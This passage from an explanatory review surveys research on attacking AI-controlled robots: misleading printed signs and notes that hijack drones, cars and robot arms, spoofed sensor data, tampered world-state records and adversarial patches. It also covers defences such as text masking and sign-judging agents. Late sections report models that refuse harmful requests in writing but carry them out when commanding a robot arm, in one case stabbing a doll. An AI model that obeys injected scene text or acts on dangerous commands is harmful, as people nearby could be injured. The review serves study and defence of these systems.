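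Ignoring instructions is also riskier for a robot. A web agent that ignores every instruction it finds on a page will usually do its job less well, whereas a delivery robot that ignores every sign may drive into a trench. The difference is one of degree, since a web agent that ignored a bank's fraud warning could also do real damage. The robot's owner also can't choose everyone whose instructions it should follow, because a road crew may legitimately redirect a robot it has never seen.

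A sign arguably needs no authority over a robot, because the robot can treat it as a report. A robot that reads "road closed" would then stop because its own goals include staying off closed roads. This design is sensible and would prevent signs from setting new tasks, but a false report could still mislead the robot, such as by sending a drone to the wrong roof because a sign there says it is clear. The designer still has to decide how far the robot should believe a sign that contradicts the rest of the scene.

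### Signs shown to drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model, on three tasks. One drone had to choose which of two roofs to land on, another had to pick out a particular police car, and a driving system had to choose its next action. The drone images came from simulators, and the driving images were real street photographs with signs added digitally.

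The attacker could not touch the vehicle or its software, but knew the task and the model's standing instructions and could test signs on the model beforehand. The attacker used an automated search to look for signs that would work from many viewpoints. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows below are for images the search had not used, and the last two are for a small robot car.

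| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing (simulated images) | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car (simulated images) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving (street photographs) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

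InternVL gave the attacker's answer on a third of the driving images even without a sign (see the no-sign columns), so adding the sign raised that rate by about 18 percentage points. The full image set was also small, with just over a hundred pictures.

For the robot car, the researchers printed the signs and set them up indoors, with a second car blocking the way, so the correct command was to stop. The percentages show how often the model responded to photographs from the car's camera with a command to proceed, not how often the car crashed. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation suggests that it had detected the obstacle but was misled by the sign. It described the obstacle, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then treated the sign as a reason to think that going ahead was safe.

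A separate landing test ran in a flight simulator, where each decision changed what the camera saw next. The drone chose the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but adding one sent it to the roof covered in debris in 92% of runs.

The same word influenced the driving system when the sign used one colour scheme but not when it used another, so authority does not fully explain these results. *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), UC Santa Cruz's own account of the work, reports that the researchers do not yet fully understand why appearance matters.

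### Notes beside a robot arm

The driving and landing tasks left the decision to the model, so a sign could pass for useful evidence. The attacker's task was harder in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), because the operator had already told the robot to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. Each model received an overhead photograph of a real workspace with a printed note on the table and returned a plan, which was not carried out on a robot arm.

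The researchers tested three models on every combination of 21 notes (20 misleading and one friendly but irrelevant), three table layouts and three versions of the command. They ran each combination ten times on each model, for a total of 5,670 trials. Because they set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, the evidence is closer to 567 distinct tests than to 5,670 independent ones.

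The plan matched the attacker's aim in 27.0% of attack trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Neither the friendly note nor notes that looked like ordinary labels ever had this effect. Notes that claimed to come from someone in charge worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, but in only 6% to 13% on Qwen.

GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the operator's command spelled out the whole sorting rule. Notes written to change the rule failed every time under simpler commands, but with the full rule stated they succeeded in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest this happened because the stated rule gave the notes something to overwrite.

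They also split the success rate into two factors, using the explanations that the models wrote alongside their plans:

attack success rate ≈ P(mentions the note) × P(complies, given that it mentions the note)

| Model | Mentions the note | Complies when it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

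GPT-4o and Gemini have similar totals for different reasons. Gemini mentioned the note more often, but GPT-4o was more likely to comply when it mentioned the note. For GPT-4o, then, the greater need is a limit on semantic authority. The compliance figures are easier to interpret than the mention figures, which Samarakoon and colleagues treat as a measure of attention. A keyword search can show that an explanation refers to a note, but it can't distinguish a model that never noticed the note from one that read it, dismissed it and wrote nothing about it.

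The researchers then tried three defences. An instruction to ignore writing in the scene reduced the attacks' success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o, 0.3% on Gemini and zero on Qwen. A second call to the same model, which checked the plan against the original command, reduced it to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero respectively. Masking all text in the image before it reached the model stopped every attack. None of the defences harmed the sorting, but sorting fruit requires no reading. The researchers warn that the defences could interfere with jobs that depend on shelf labels, food packaging or medicine labels.

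### Signs for a system the attacker cannot try out

The attacker in *CHAI* could practise on the target model. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. Their attacker cannot send the deployed system any questions and does not know what its user will ask, so the attacker has to prepare the text in advance.

The researchers tested 10 models in two simulators, one indoor and one urban, on answering questions, planning tasks and navigating, with more than 100 user requests. The attack success rate was above 70% for most model-task combinations and reached 98%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most resistant, with a rate of 16% to 35%, which the researchers suggest may be because it is worse at reading text in images. On a real vehicle with a camera, navigation attacks succeeded 80% to 98% of the time across six models.

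An attack counted as successful if the model's output contained a word the attacker had chosen. This test is loose for question answering, because a model might repeat the word while only describing the sign. It is stricter for navigation, where the model had to reply with one of six listed actions, but it still measures the command and not where the vehicle went.

As with the smart glasses, attacks on the real vehicle succeeded far less often at a distance, with rates of 81% to 99% at one metre and 5% to 36% at five. Distance protects a robot driving towards the sign only until it gets close. A viewing angle of 60 degrees reduced success to between 3% and 31%, and heavy blur from rough ground reduced it to between 25% and 55%. Darkness had less effect, with rates of 55% to 97% at night. The tests were fairly controlled and the models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates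 may not carry over to current robots.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) leaves out the camera and adds the text of an imagined notice directly to the planner's list of observations. A real camera and text reader would sometimes garble the words, so the paper's success rates are an upper bound on what a real notice could achieve through that planner.

Like Samarakoon and colleagues, Ling and colleagues found that masking all text gave the best protection. Masking only suspicious words kept ordinary signs readable but missed attacks whose wording looked innocent.

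### Trust-boundary confusion

A robot that masks every sign is safe from misleading ones but also misses genuine ones. Chang and colleagues call the difficulty of responding to legitimate cues while resisting misleading ones "trust boundary confusion". They say a system fails open if it accepts all scene text and fails closed if it rejects all of it. Failing closed can lead a robot to drive past a barrier, although engineers often think of it as the safe choice.

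The robot's plan can be written as A(Iᵤ, Iᵥ), where Iᵤ is the user's instruction and Iᵥ is the instruction in the scene. Scene text is helpful if the resulting plan meets the safety constraints, even when it overrides the user. It is misleading if the plan departs from the user's intention or breaks those constraints.

Taken literally, these definitions overlap. A genuine "road closed" sign meets both, because it keeps the robot safe and also makes it depart from an order to drive ahead. A prankster's "road closed" sign does the same. The two signs differ in whether the road is in fact closed, which cannot be determined from the text or the plan. For their experiments, Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which examples were helpful.

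The experiments covered seven models and two kinds of job. In 250 cases the model edited a picture, and in 100 it planned how a robot should handle objects in a room. Helpful text included a copyright notice on a picture and a notice that a microwave was out of use. Misleading text tried to change the task or add a harmful step. The researchers counted the text as followed if it moved the model's plan closer to the text's aim than to the user's. These are the results for picture editing, before and after they added a defence:

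| Model | Misleading text followed, before | After | Helpful text followed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

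The undefended GPT-5 ignored almost everything written in the image, as its score for helpful text shows, so it would look perfectly secure if judged only by its attack success rate. Most of the models could detect more than 80% of the text when asked to look for it, so poor reading was not why GPT-5 ignored it.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most models are more easily misled than helped, and they found the robot-handling tasks the most vulnerable. In the picture-editing results, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more easily misled than helped, so the conclusion seems to rest on the handling tasks.

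### A defence that judges each sign

The defence divides the work among three calls to the same model:

- An observation agent copies out every instruction, warning and symbol in the image without judging any of them.
- A judgement agent compares that list with the user's request, under safety rules for the kind of work involved, and labels the scene text helpful or misleading.
- A planning agent follows only one source. If the label is "helpful", it acts on the scene text and no longer sees the user's request. If the label is "misleading", it follows the user and disregards the text.

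Observation without judgement made some models less safe. Gemini's rate of following misleading text rose from 5.5% to 36.0%, and Claude's from 11.5% to 29.1%, presumably because the models now attended to the text but had no separate step for assessing it. With judgement alone, the same two models followed almost no helpful text. A filter that removed every embedded instruction from GPT-4o's images blocked all the text, both misleading and helpful. Over both kinds of job, the full defence reduced the average rate of following misleading text to about 2.5%.

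The researchers also tried the defence on a real robot arm run by GPT-4o. A user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, although a handwritten note warned that the paint was still wet. Without the defence, the system moved the toy anyway. In another trial, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained words about stopping. With the defence, the system raised an alert about the paint and went ahead with the other request despite the artwork.

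In tests on edited street photographs, an unprotected driving system turned right because of a billboard. In another scene, it followed the user's instruction to drive forward despite a "Road Closed" sign. The protected version ignored the billboard and stopped for the sign. In a landing scene modelled on one in *CHAI*, the protected version rejected a sign labelling a roof as safe, because people were visible on the roof. These cases are demonstrations without success rates, and only the arm was a physical robot.

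The roof sign was easier to judge because the image contradicted it. A photograph cannot show whether paint is dry or whether a road is closed beyond the next bend, so the judgement agent has to rely on how plausible the sign looks, and an attacker can make a plausible sign. If the agent mislabels the sign, the planning agent treats it as fully authoritative and drops the user's request.

The judgement agent also has to read the attacker's words. Chang and colleagues found that one style of wording remained a threat because text copied out of an image can act as a new prompt injection in the next call. Three calls instead of one may be too slow for driving, and specialised settings such as hospitals would need more detailed rules. The defence also needs a separate planning step, which designs such as *SignNav* (2026) lack because they learn to map camera images and sign information directly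 to movement.

Authentication could help where the owner controls the site, as in a warehouse. The owner could decide who may post instructions and give each official sign a code that the robot can verify. UC Santa Cruz lists authentication among the group's plans for future research. Burbano and colleagues doubt that it would work on public streets or in disaster zones, where nobody can list in advance everyone whose instructions a robot should follow. They argue that in those places the robot has to decide whether an instruction fits its physical state, its surroundings and its mission.

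A cruder rule would let scene text make a robot more cautious but never less so. The robot would heed signs about wet paint or a closed road, and no sign could make it treat a crowded roof as safe. But it could not follow directions to a room or signs for a detour, because these call for movement, so it would lose much of the benefit of reading. The rule would also do nothing against an attacker who only wants the robot to stop.

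## False sensor readings and false facts about the world

An attacker can use a sign to give a robot an order, such as to send all bins to bay 9, or a false fact, such as that bay 9 is empty. Attackers can also supply false facts without written text, by interfering with the robot's sensors or with the records its software builds from sensor readings. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish instruction integrity, which means that the robot follows the right person's order, from fact integrity, which means that what it treats as true about the scene is true.

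Suppose the supervisor asks the warehouse robot to take the blue bin from bay 4 to the packing table. An attacker feeds the robot's software a false reading of an obstacle blocking the main aisle, so the planner picks another route, along a walkway that staff use. Or the attacker shifts the robot's recorded position by two metres, and the robot steers into a workbench where its map shows the entrance to bay 4. In both cases the planner receives the correct order and follows it, so Samarakoon and colleagues' defence against misleading notes, which compares the plan with the operator's command, would not detect the attack.

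False facts can mislead a software agent too. An office assistant that reads the wrong delivery date in an email will book a meeting for the wrong day. Nearly all of the assistant's facts are text or data that somebody wrote, but many of the robot's are physical measurements, which have no sender and which a person nearby may be able to disturb.

### Sensor attacks before language models

Most of these attacks are older than LLM-controlled robots. *SoK* (2022), a survey of false-signal attacks on robotic vehicles, cites work from 2016 on controlling drones through false sensor input. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, took eight attacks from earlier security research, six on cameras and two on microphones, and tried them on VLAs. The main routes are these:

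- **Cameras.** An attacker can place a misleading pattern in view, shine light into the lens, or disturb the camera's electronics with radio interference. Even sound can work, because ultrasound can make a stabilised camera correct for movement that isn't happening, which blurs the picture.
- **Microphones.** Ultrasound or a laser can add speech to a recording without anyone in the room hearing it. This usually damages instruction integrity, since the robot treats speech as a command.
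- **LiDAR.** This sensor measures distance by timing reflected laser light, so false light pulses can corrupt its picture of nearby obstacles. *GhostImage* (2020) describes such attacks as considerably easier than its own attack on cameras, because the attacker can send pulses straight into the sensor.
- **Location signals.** False satellite signals can give a robot the wrong position.

Adding a language model to a robot creates few new sensor entry points. The main change is that a false reading can spread further. In a conventional robot, a false obstacle typically reaches the collision-avoidance software, and the robot swerves or stops as its engineers intended. In a robot like the one Nagaraja and colleagues diagrammed, the reading also reaches the planner's prompt as words, such as "front: blocked", and the planner may then choose another route, fetch a different bin or abandon the job.

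Converting sensor readings into words also discards evidence. A LiDAR scan contains hundreds of distances, and an engineer might notice that they describe an impossible shape, but a planner that receives only the word "blocked" can't make that check. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From bits to atoms* that attacks on perception or location can escape detection by high-level checks on meaning and lead to unsafe actions.

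### RIPA and its three sensory channels

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) studied this conversion in a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The robot ran on ROS 2, widely used middleware that carries messages between a robot's sensors, planner and motors. The language model received text and replied with an action label, which other software turned into a wheel speed.

False input could arrive through three channels:

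- Text-reading software copied words from a camera image.
- Transcription software wrote down speech.
- A summarising program sorted 360 LiDAR distances into eight directions and described each one in words.

The first two channels carried false instructions, and the third carried false facts.

In the main experiment, Dorzhiev sent text straight into the channel that the camera and microphone share. A normal label sent the robot to zone A, and an attack succeeded if the robot drove towards zone B. Each of five models received three attack texts 100 times. One text openly cancelled the first instruction, and the other two relied on formatting.

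| Model | Approximate size (parameters) | Open cancellation | First formatting attack | Second formatting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter model failed every time, while two models of intermediate size resisted the open cancellation. Dorzhiev suspects that training methods matter more than size, but the experiment can't separate the two because it covers one model per size and the models come from different families.

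The 100 repetitions mattered mainly for DeepSeek, because the other four models gave the same result every time. DeepSeek looked completely vulnerable to the second formatting attack after five runs, but the attack succeeded in only 61% of 100 runs. About 15 of those runs timed out and counted as failed attacks, so the success rate among completed runs was about 72%. Repeating a text shows how consistently a model responds to it, but three texts are too few to rank the models with much confidence. The robot was also supposed to take its destination from the label, so the models had to choose between two instructions in one text, which is harder than ignoring an unrelated sign.

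The tests of the separate channels were smaller. Text-reading software copied the attack text correctly from computer-generated images, without a physical camera. For sound, Dorzhiev transcribed synthetic speech once and gave each transcript to DeepSeek 30 times. The attacks succeeded in 29 or 30 of the 30 runs, even with a word error rate of 92%, so transcription errors are poor protection if the meaning survives.

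False LiDAR readings produced the attacker's intended response in all 90 runs on DeepSeek. The robot turned away from an obstacle that didn't exist, and stopped when the readings showed obstacles all around it. A conventional robot should do the same with those readings. But the model also stopped when the readings showed a clear path ahead and obstacles in the other seven directions, although a program working directly from the distances could have driven forward. Dorzhiev concludes that the model accepted the description without checking it against other sensors or earlier readings.

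The attacker in the LiDAR test could already send messages inside the robot's middleware, and Dorzhiev points out that the same access would let the attacker command the motors directly. False readings would be harder to detect than direct commands, because the logs would show a robot responding sensibly to obstacles. Authenticating the messages would block this attack.

Dorzhiev also built a filter that applies a set of rules to incoming text and passes suspicious messages to a second language model. It stopped every attack of the kinds it was designed for and blocked none of 20 ordinary commands. Against 19 disguised attacks, each tried 30 times, it let through 58 of 570 attempts, or 10.2%. All 58 came from two of the attacks, which never reached the second model because the rules had passed them as clean.

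The filter may also block more legitimate orders than the test suggests. One of its rules rejects any message that names both zones, so it would block an order to carry a bin from zone A to zone B. All 20 ordinary commands in the test named only one zone. The filter doesn't check the LiDAR description, and extending it there would probably help little, because a false distance doesn't look like an instruction.

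### False facts after correct sensing

An attacker can alter the world state built from sensor readings without tampering with the sensors. Liu and colleagues include the robot's joint angles and what it can reach in that state.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a rule against entering the maintenance cage while anyone is inside. The camera detects a technician there, but someone changes the stored record to "empty". The planner checks the rule against that record and sends the robot in. A forged report that the gripper is holding a bin could also make the robot deliver nothing and mark the order complete. Better cameras would not prevent either error, because the false data enters after the camera's reading, and stricter safety training would not help because the planner is already following its rules.

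Researchers have studied world-state attacks far less than sensor attacks. Of the 58 attack records in Liu and colleagues' survey, 29 involve sensors and four involve the world state. Liu and colleagues warn that such counts measure research attention, not danger. World-state attacks usually require access to the robot's software or to a system that shares data with it, so a stranger would find them harder to carry out than putting a printed pattern on a shelf.

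### Patterns, objects and lasers against real robot arms

An adversarial patch, like the one that made bay 4 look like bay 9, is a pattern computed to mislead a vision model. Researchers have tested such patches against real robot arms controlled by VLAs and measured whether the arm completed its task.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed an 18-centimetre square patch in the workspace of an arm run by OpenVLA, an openly published model. They designed the patch using only the opening frames of a task, because a real attacker would rarely see the whole task in advance. The attack still required information from inside the model.

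Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, wrapped a computed texture around a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres. They tested the ball on a two-armed robot with two models, RDT and π0. The attacker saw only the models' outputs, but computing the texture took about a week on a powerful processor.

| Attack | Model and task | Task success without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
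| Patch (Wang, Han and colleagues) | OpenVLA, bottle into pot | 72% | 12% |
| Patch (Wang, Han and colleagues) | OpenVLA, toy between bowls | 58% | 8% |
| Ball (Yang and colleagues) | RDT, average of five tasks | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Ball (Yang and colleagues) | π0, average of five tasks | 60.2% | 28.4% |

Image compression almost removed the effect of the faint noise in Chang and colleagues' tests but did little against the patch. In simulation, the share of failed tasks with the patch fell only from 81% to 79%.

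Some of the damage may come simply from putting an unfamiliar object on the table. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested a random patch in simulation alongside computed ones. It cut one robot model's average success from 95.5% to 62.25%, more than half of the drop caused by their best computed patch. On another model, the random patch lowered success by about seven percentage points, while a computed patch lowered it by 57. A study without a random patch for comparison can therefore overstate how much of the failure is due to the attacker's computation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) instead compares a real arm's behavior with and without a printed patch. The arm left its task when the patch came into view, resumed when the researchers removed it, and left the task again when they put it back.

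The sensor attacks in *Phantom Menace* had even larger effects. Lu and colleagues tested four VLAs on a real arm, running ten trials of each attack on each model. Without an attack, the models completed between five and ten of their ten trials. With a laser aimed at the camera, no model completed a trial. In the failed trials, the arm dropped objects, collided with things or grasped the wrong item, among other errors.

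Added speech had a much more uneven effect. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an extra component for following instructions, fell from eight successes to none, while π0 fell only from ten to nine. The researchers suggest that π0 may have memorised which actions go with which scenes. If so, the false order affected it less partly because any order would have.

The researchers also retrained the models on a mixture of clean and disturbed images. In simulation, OpenVLA's success under medium ultrasound blur rose from zero to about 67% on one set of tasks, with a small average loss in normal performance. Under one kind of radio interference, it rose only from 0.6% to 3.4% on the same tasks. The retraining included the same six kinds of camera attack as the test, so these results are weak evidence of protection against a new kind.

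### How one error leads to the next

A VLA chooses a short series of movements, takes new pictures and chooses again. If a patch diverts the arm's first movement, a camera on the wrist then films the table from an unexpected position. The model bases its next movement on that view, which may take the arm further off course. Ma and colleagues add that robots rarely pass uncertainty from perception to planning, so they often continue when they should slow down or look again.

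A simple model shows when this matters:

eₜ₊₁ = g × eₜ + d

Here e is the arm's distance off course, d is the new error that the attack adds at each step, and g is the share of the old error that carries over. If d is 2 millimetres and the robot corrects half of its error at each step, g is 0.5 and the error settles at 4 millimetres, which may not matter. If each error instead makes the next view slightly more misleading, so that g is 1.1 with the same d, the arm is about 11 centimetres off course after 20 steps.

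In simulation, Wang, Han and colleagues found that their patch usually turned the robot's first movement by 30 to 60 degrees. This error could grow, but on tasks with short, tightly constrained movements the robot could sometimes correct it before the end. The attack left 72% of these tasks unfinished, compared with 89% of the longest tasks.

Those figures count every unfinished task, including those the robot would have failed anyway. Without any attack, OpenVLA failed about 15% of the same short tasks and 46% of the long ones in Lu and colleagues' tests. Combining the two studies suggests that the patch spoiled roughly two-thirds of the short tasks that would otherwise have succeeded, and roughly four-fifths of the long ones. But it spoiled nearly nine-tenths of another set of fairly short tasks, so task length can't fully explain the difference.

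*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) notes that smoothed movements and mechanical redundancy in a real robot can partly compensate for bad decisions. A software agent can also build on its mistakes, but it can often reopen the original page, while a robot that has knocked over a bottle can't return to the earlier scene.

### Angle, light and distance

The main objection to this research is that patterns designed on a computer stop working in the physical world. *AdvScene* (2026) lists changes in viewpoint, lighting and distance among the central challenges for physical attacks, and describes evaluation as still limited.

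Tests on ordinary object-detection software partly support the objection. In *AngleRoCL* (2025), an older kind of patch failed completely in every physical scene, while patches designed to work from many angles averaged 38% to 69% success. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that a detector's accuracy score under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from zero to nine metres. Brighter light also weakened the patch. The patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best head-on at 1 to 1.5 metres.

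A robot arm is easier to attack this way because its cameras stay close to a table under steady indoor light. The patch in the test with the bottle and pot also roughly faced the camera. Yang and colleagues found that, in simulation, the ball cut RDT's success by 32 percentage points when all three cameras could see it and by 16 when only one could. On the real robot, the ball kept about four-fifths of its simulated effect. In simulated scenes with varied light and clutter, π0's success still fell from 35.4% to 1.9%. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) also reports that its textured objects, which were designed to allow for changes in lighting, were only slightly less effective on real robots than in simulation.

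Some attacks did much more damage on the real arm than in simulation, although Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as closely aligned. Under strong projected light, π0 succeeded in 77% to 98% of simulated trials, depending on the tasks, but in one of ten real trials. The real task was different, and the model had learned it from only an hour of demonstrations, so it may have been fragile under any disturbance.

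The objection is therefore strongest for a mobile robot that passes a pattern at changing distances and angles, as it was for printed signs, and weaker for an arm that works in front of a fixed camera. Getting a patch to work on a second model can be as hard as getting it to work in the real world. In simulated tests in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026), two kinds of patch left OpenVLA with almost no successes but did not reduce π0's success on one set of tasks.

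### Checking the camera against the joints

The same researchers found that patches which work across many tasks tend to distort the model's picture of the robot's own arm. Some patches look to the model like a second arm, while others hide the real one. The joint sensors still report where the arm is, so the researchers compare the two:

1. Software uses the joint angles and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image.
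2. It divides the image into cells and measures how strongly the model's internal features in each cell resemble a robot.
3. It calculates how far this visual evidence lies from the expected position.

In simplified form, the score is

D = √(Σ wₖ × dₖ²)

where wₖ is cell k's share of the robot-like evidence and dₖ is its distance from the nearest cell where the arm should be. If all the evidence lies on the real arm, D is zero. If a quarter of it lies on a patch eight cells away, D is √(0.25 × 64) = 4. When D is too high, the software hides the most suspicious cells from the model.

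On a real robot arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl, the patch cut successes from 19 of 20 to 5 of 20. The check detected the attack in all 20 trials and raised successes to 16. In simulation, attackers who knew about the check could make patches that it missed, but those patches lost most of their effect.

The researchers acknowledge that the check can't detect a patch that changes only how the model sees the duck or the bowl. The check also assumes the joint readings are true, so an attacker who can alter them inside the robot's software could corrupt the reference the camera is checked against.

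## From harmful text to harmful motion

A command can be dangerous even when every sensor on the warehouse robot is accurate and every fact in its world state is true. If a supervisor types "move forward", moving is safe in an empty hall but dangerous if a colleague is kneeling a metre ahead, even though the words and the motor command are the same. Huang and colleagues use this example to explain why defences built for chatbots work poorly on robots. A chatbot's filter can flag text that is harmful wherever it appears, but a robot's filter can't simply forbid "move forward". The robot also can't refuse to move whenever it is unsure, because stopping can do harm too.

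### Dangers missing from the instruction

Sun and Zhang (2026) turn this difference into a definition in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*. Let I be the instruction, K the model's general knowledge and O what it observes in the scene. The function h equals 1 if these three together are enough to conclude that carrying out the instruction is unsafe, and 0 otherwise.

- Instruction-explicit danger: h(I, K) = 1
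- Environment-grounded danger: h(I, K) = 0, but h(I, K, O) = 1

A filter that reads only the instruction can't catch dangers that depend on the robot's surroundings. Routine actions become dangerous when the robot turns on an induction cooker with an empty pot on it, or flips a switch that powers a soldering iron someone left on a wooden desk.

Sun and Zhang built 36 tasks in which coding agents, language models that write and run programs, control a robot arm. They tested three OpenAI models in simulation, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. In tasks where a well-meaning user had overlooked a danger, the arm reached an unsafe state 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and setting. No model declined any task or asked for confirmation first. The benchmark is small and all the models come from one company, but the result suggests that giving a model a camera doesn't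 make it check for danger.

### Four claims, tested against software agents

Ma and colleagues make four claims about why robots are harder to secure than either language models or older machines. Their survey draws on other people's experiments and doesn't directly compare robots with software agents, so the comparisons with software below are this reference's own.

Ma and colleagues argue that an action can match the request, make logical sense and still be physically unsafe. A robot asked to grasp a fragile glass quickly may accelerate harder than friction allows, so that the glass slips or breaks. They trace this to training text, which rarely includes contact points, the direction of forces or friction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark where robot-control models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but did something unsafe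 in 18% to 28% of episodes, with no attacker involved.

Software agents have a milder version of this problem. A software assistant asked to send the sales figures to everyone on a project may follow the instruction exactly and reveal them to an outside contractor on the list. But the rule it broke about who may read the file is probably written down somewhere it could check, whereas the friction between a robot's rubber fingertip and a wet glass usually isn't.

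The same action can have very different results depending on the physical state. Control theory writes this as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), where the next state depends on both the current state s and the action a. Pushing a box to the edge of a table is a sensible way to make room, unless the box can fall on someone. Digital actions depend on state too. A command to empty the current folder is harmless or disastrous depending on which folder is open, so Ma and colleagues draw the contrast too sharply when they say that identical inputs produce identical outputs in digital systems. The difference is how well the agent can know the state. A program can list the folder's contents exactly, while a robot has to estimate weights, friction and where people are.

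Ma and colleagues also claim that small errors grow as they pass between perception, decisions and movement, as when an arm's wrong first movement gave its wrist camera a misleading view. Errors can also grow in software without any movement. Li, Luo and colleagues describe a coding agent that practised simulated robot tasks and had to write its own program for detecting success, which it calibrated on 16 attempts. The program then declared 699 later attempts successful, 91% of them wrongly, and the agent's memory stored those verdicts as facts. That run scored 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same setup. Although the attempts were simulated movements, the error spread through a saved record, which can happen in any software agent with a memory.

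The remaining claim is that safe parts don't necessarily make a safe whole. A robot may tighten every bolt correctly but in an order that leaves the joint weak. The same can happen between the layers of a robot's software, which Ma and colleagues write as three separate choices:

g* = argmax U(g | x)

τ* = argmin J₁(τ | g*, ŝ)

u* = argmin J₂(u | τ*, ŝ)

The first layer picks the goal g that best fits the instruction x. The next picks the path τ that minimizes some quantity, such as length, given that goal and the estimated state ŝ. The last picks the motor commands u that follow the path most closely. The criteria for these choices rarely include physical risk. Suppose the supervisor asks for a bin and mentions that the glass inside is cracked. If the first layer reduces this to "take the bin to the packing table", the path may cross a bumpy ramp that could break the glass, and the motors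 will still follow it exactly.

This claim applies fully to software agents. Sun and Zhang point out that program calls that are each harmless can together cause harm. For example, an assistant that may read the payroll file and send email can leak everyone's salary using only permitted steps. So the first two of the four claims are the most specific to robots, because a robot's safety depends on physical quantities that it can only estimate and that seldom appear in its training text.

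### What a model says and what it commands

A model may know that an action is dangerous and command it anyway. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven leading models on five unsafe instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. They kept the models and tasks the same and changed what each model had to produce. These are the results with simulated robot arms:

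| What the model produced | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
| A written plan, when told that it controlled a robot | 84% |
| A program for the robot, without camera images | 25% |
| Gripper positions, from camera images | 19% |
| Gripper positions, from images and a list of the objects | 18% |
| Joint angles, from camera images | 19% |

Most of the drop in refusals occurs when the model goes from writing instructions to writing a program, before it sees a camera image. Software agents also write programs, and Sun, Leet and colleagues cite earlier findings that models refuse less when they work as agents in a loop. The robot's body may therefore contribute less to the problem than the paper's title suggests.

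The models refused the burner instruction in 51 of 70 written plans but in none of the gripper trials. Missing information doesn't explain the drop, because the models had the same list of objects in the written-plan test and in one of the gripper tests.

On a real two-armed robot, six models refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper positions, and three of them refused 41% of 252 trials with joint angles. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of its trials on the robot, although it had refused every written request. The records suggest several causes. Sometimes the model misidentified an object, as when GPT-6 Sol failed to recognise a baby doll. Sometimes it named the object but missed the consequence. In the 174 runs where a model went along with the burner instruction, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models bring up these dangers in text. In three attempts, GPT-5.6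 Sol identified the doll and stabbed it, which it had always refused to do when asked in writing.

The doll also provides some evidence that seeing the scene can make a model more cautious. Two Claude models complied with every user's written request about it, yet it drew more refusals than any other object once models controlled the robot. About half of the refusals made before the real robot moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. The study used one wording per task and few trials for each combination, and another language model labelled the simulated results.

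Grover (2026) ran a smaller and more direct comparison in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*. GPT-6 Astra controlled a cheap robot arm in five trials of each of three harmful household tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. When Grover showed the model the opening camera images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times and accepted all 15 harmless alternatives. When it controlled the arm, it attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials.

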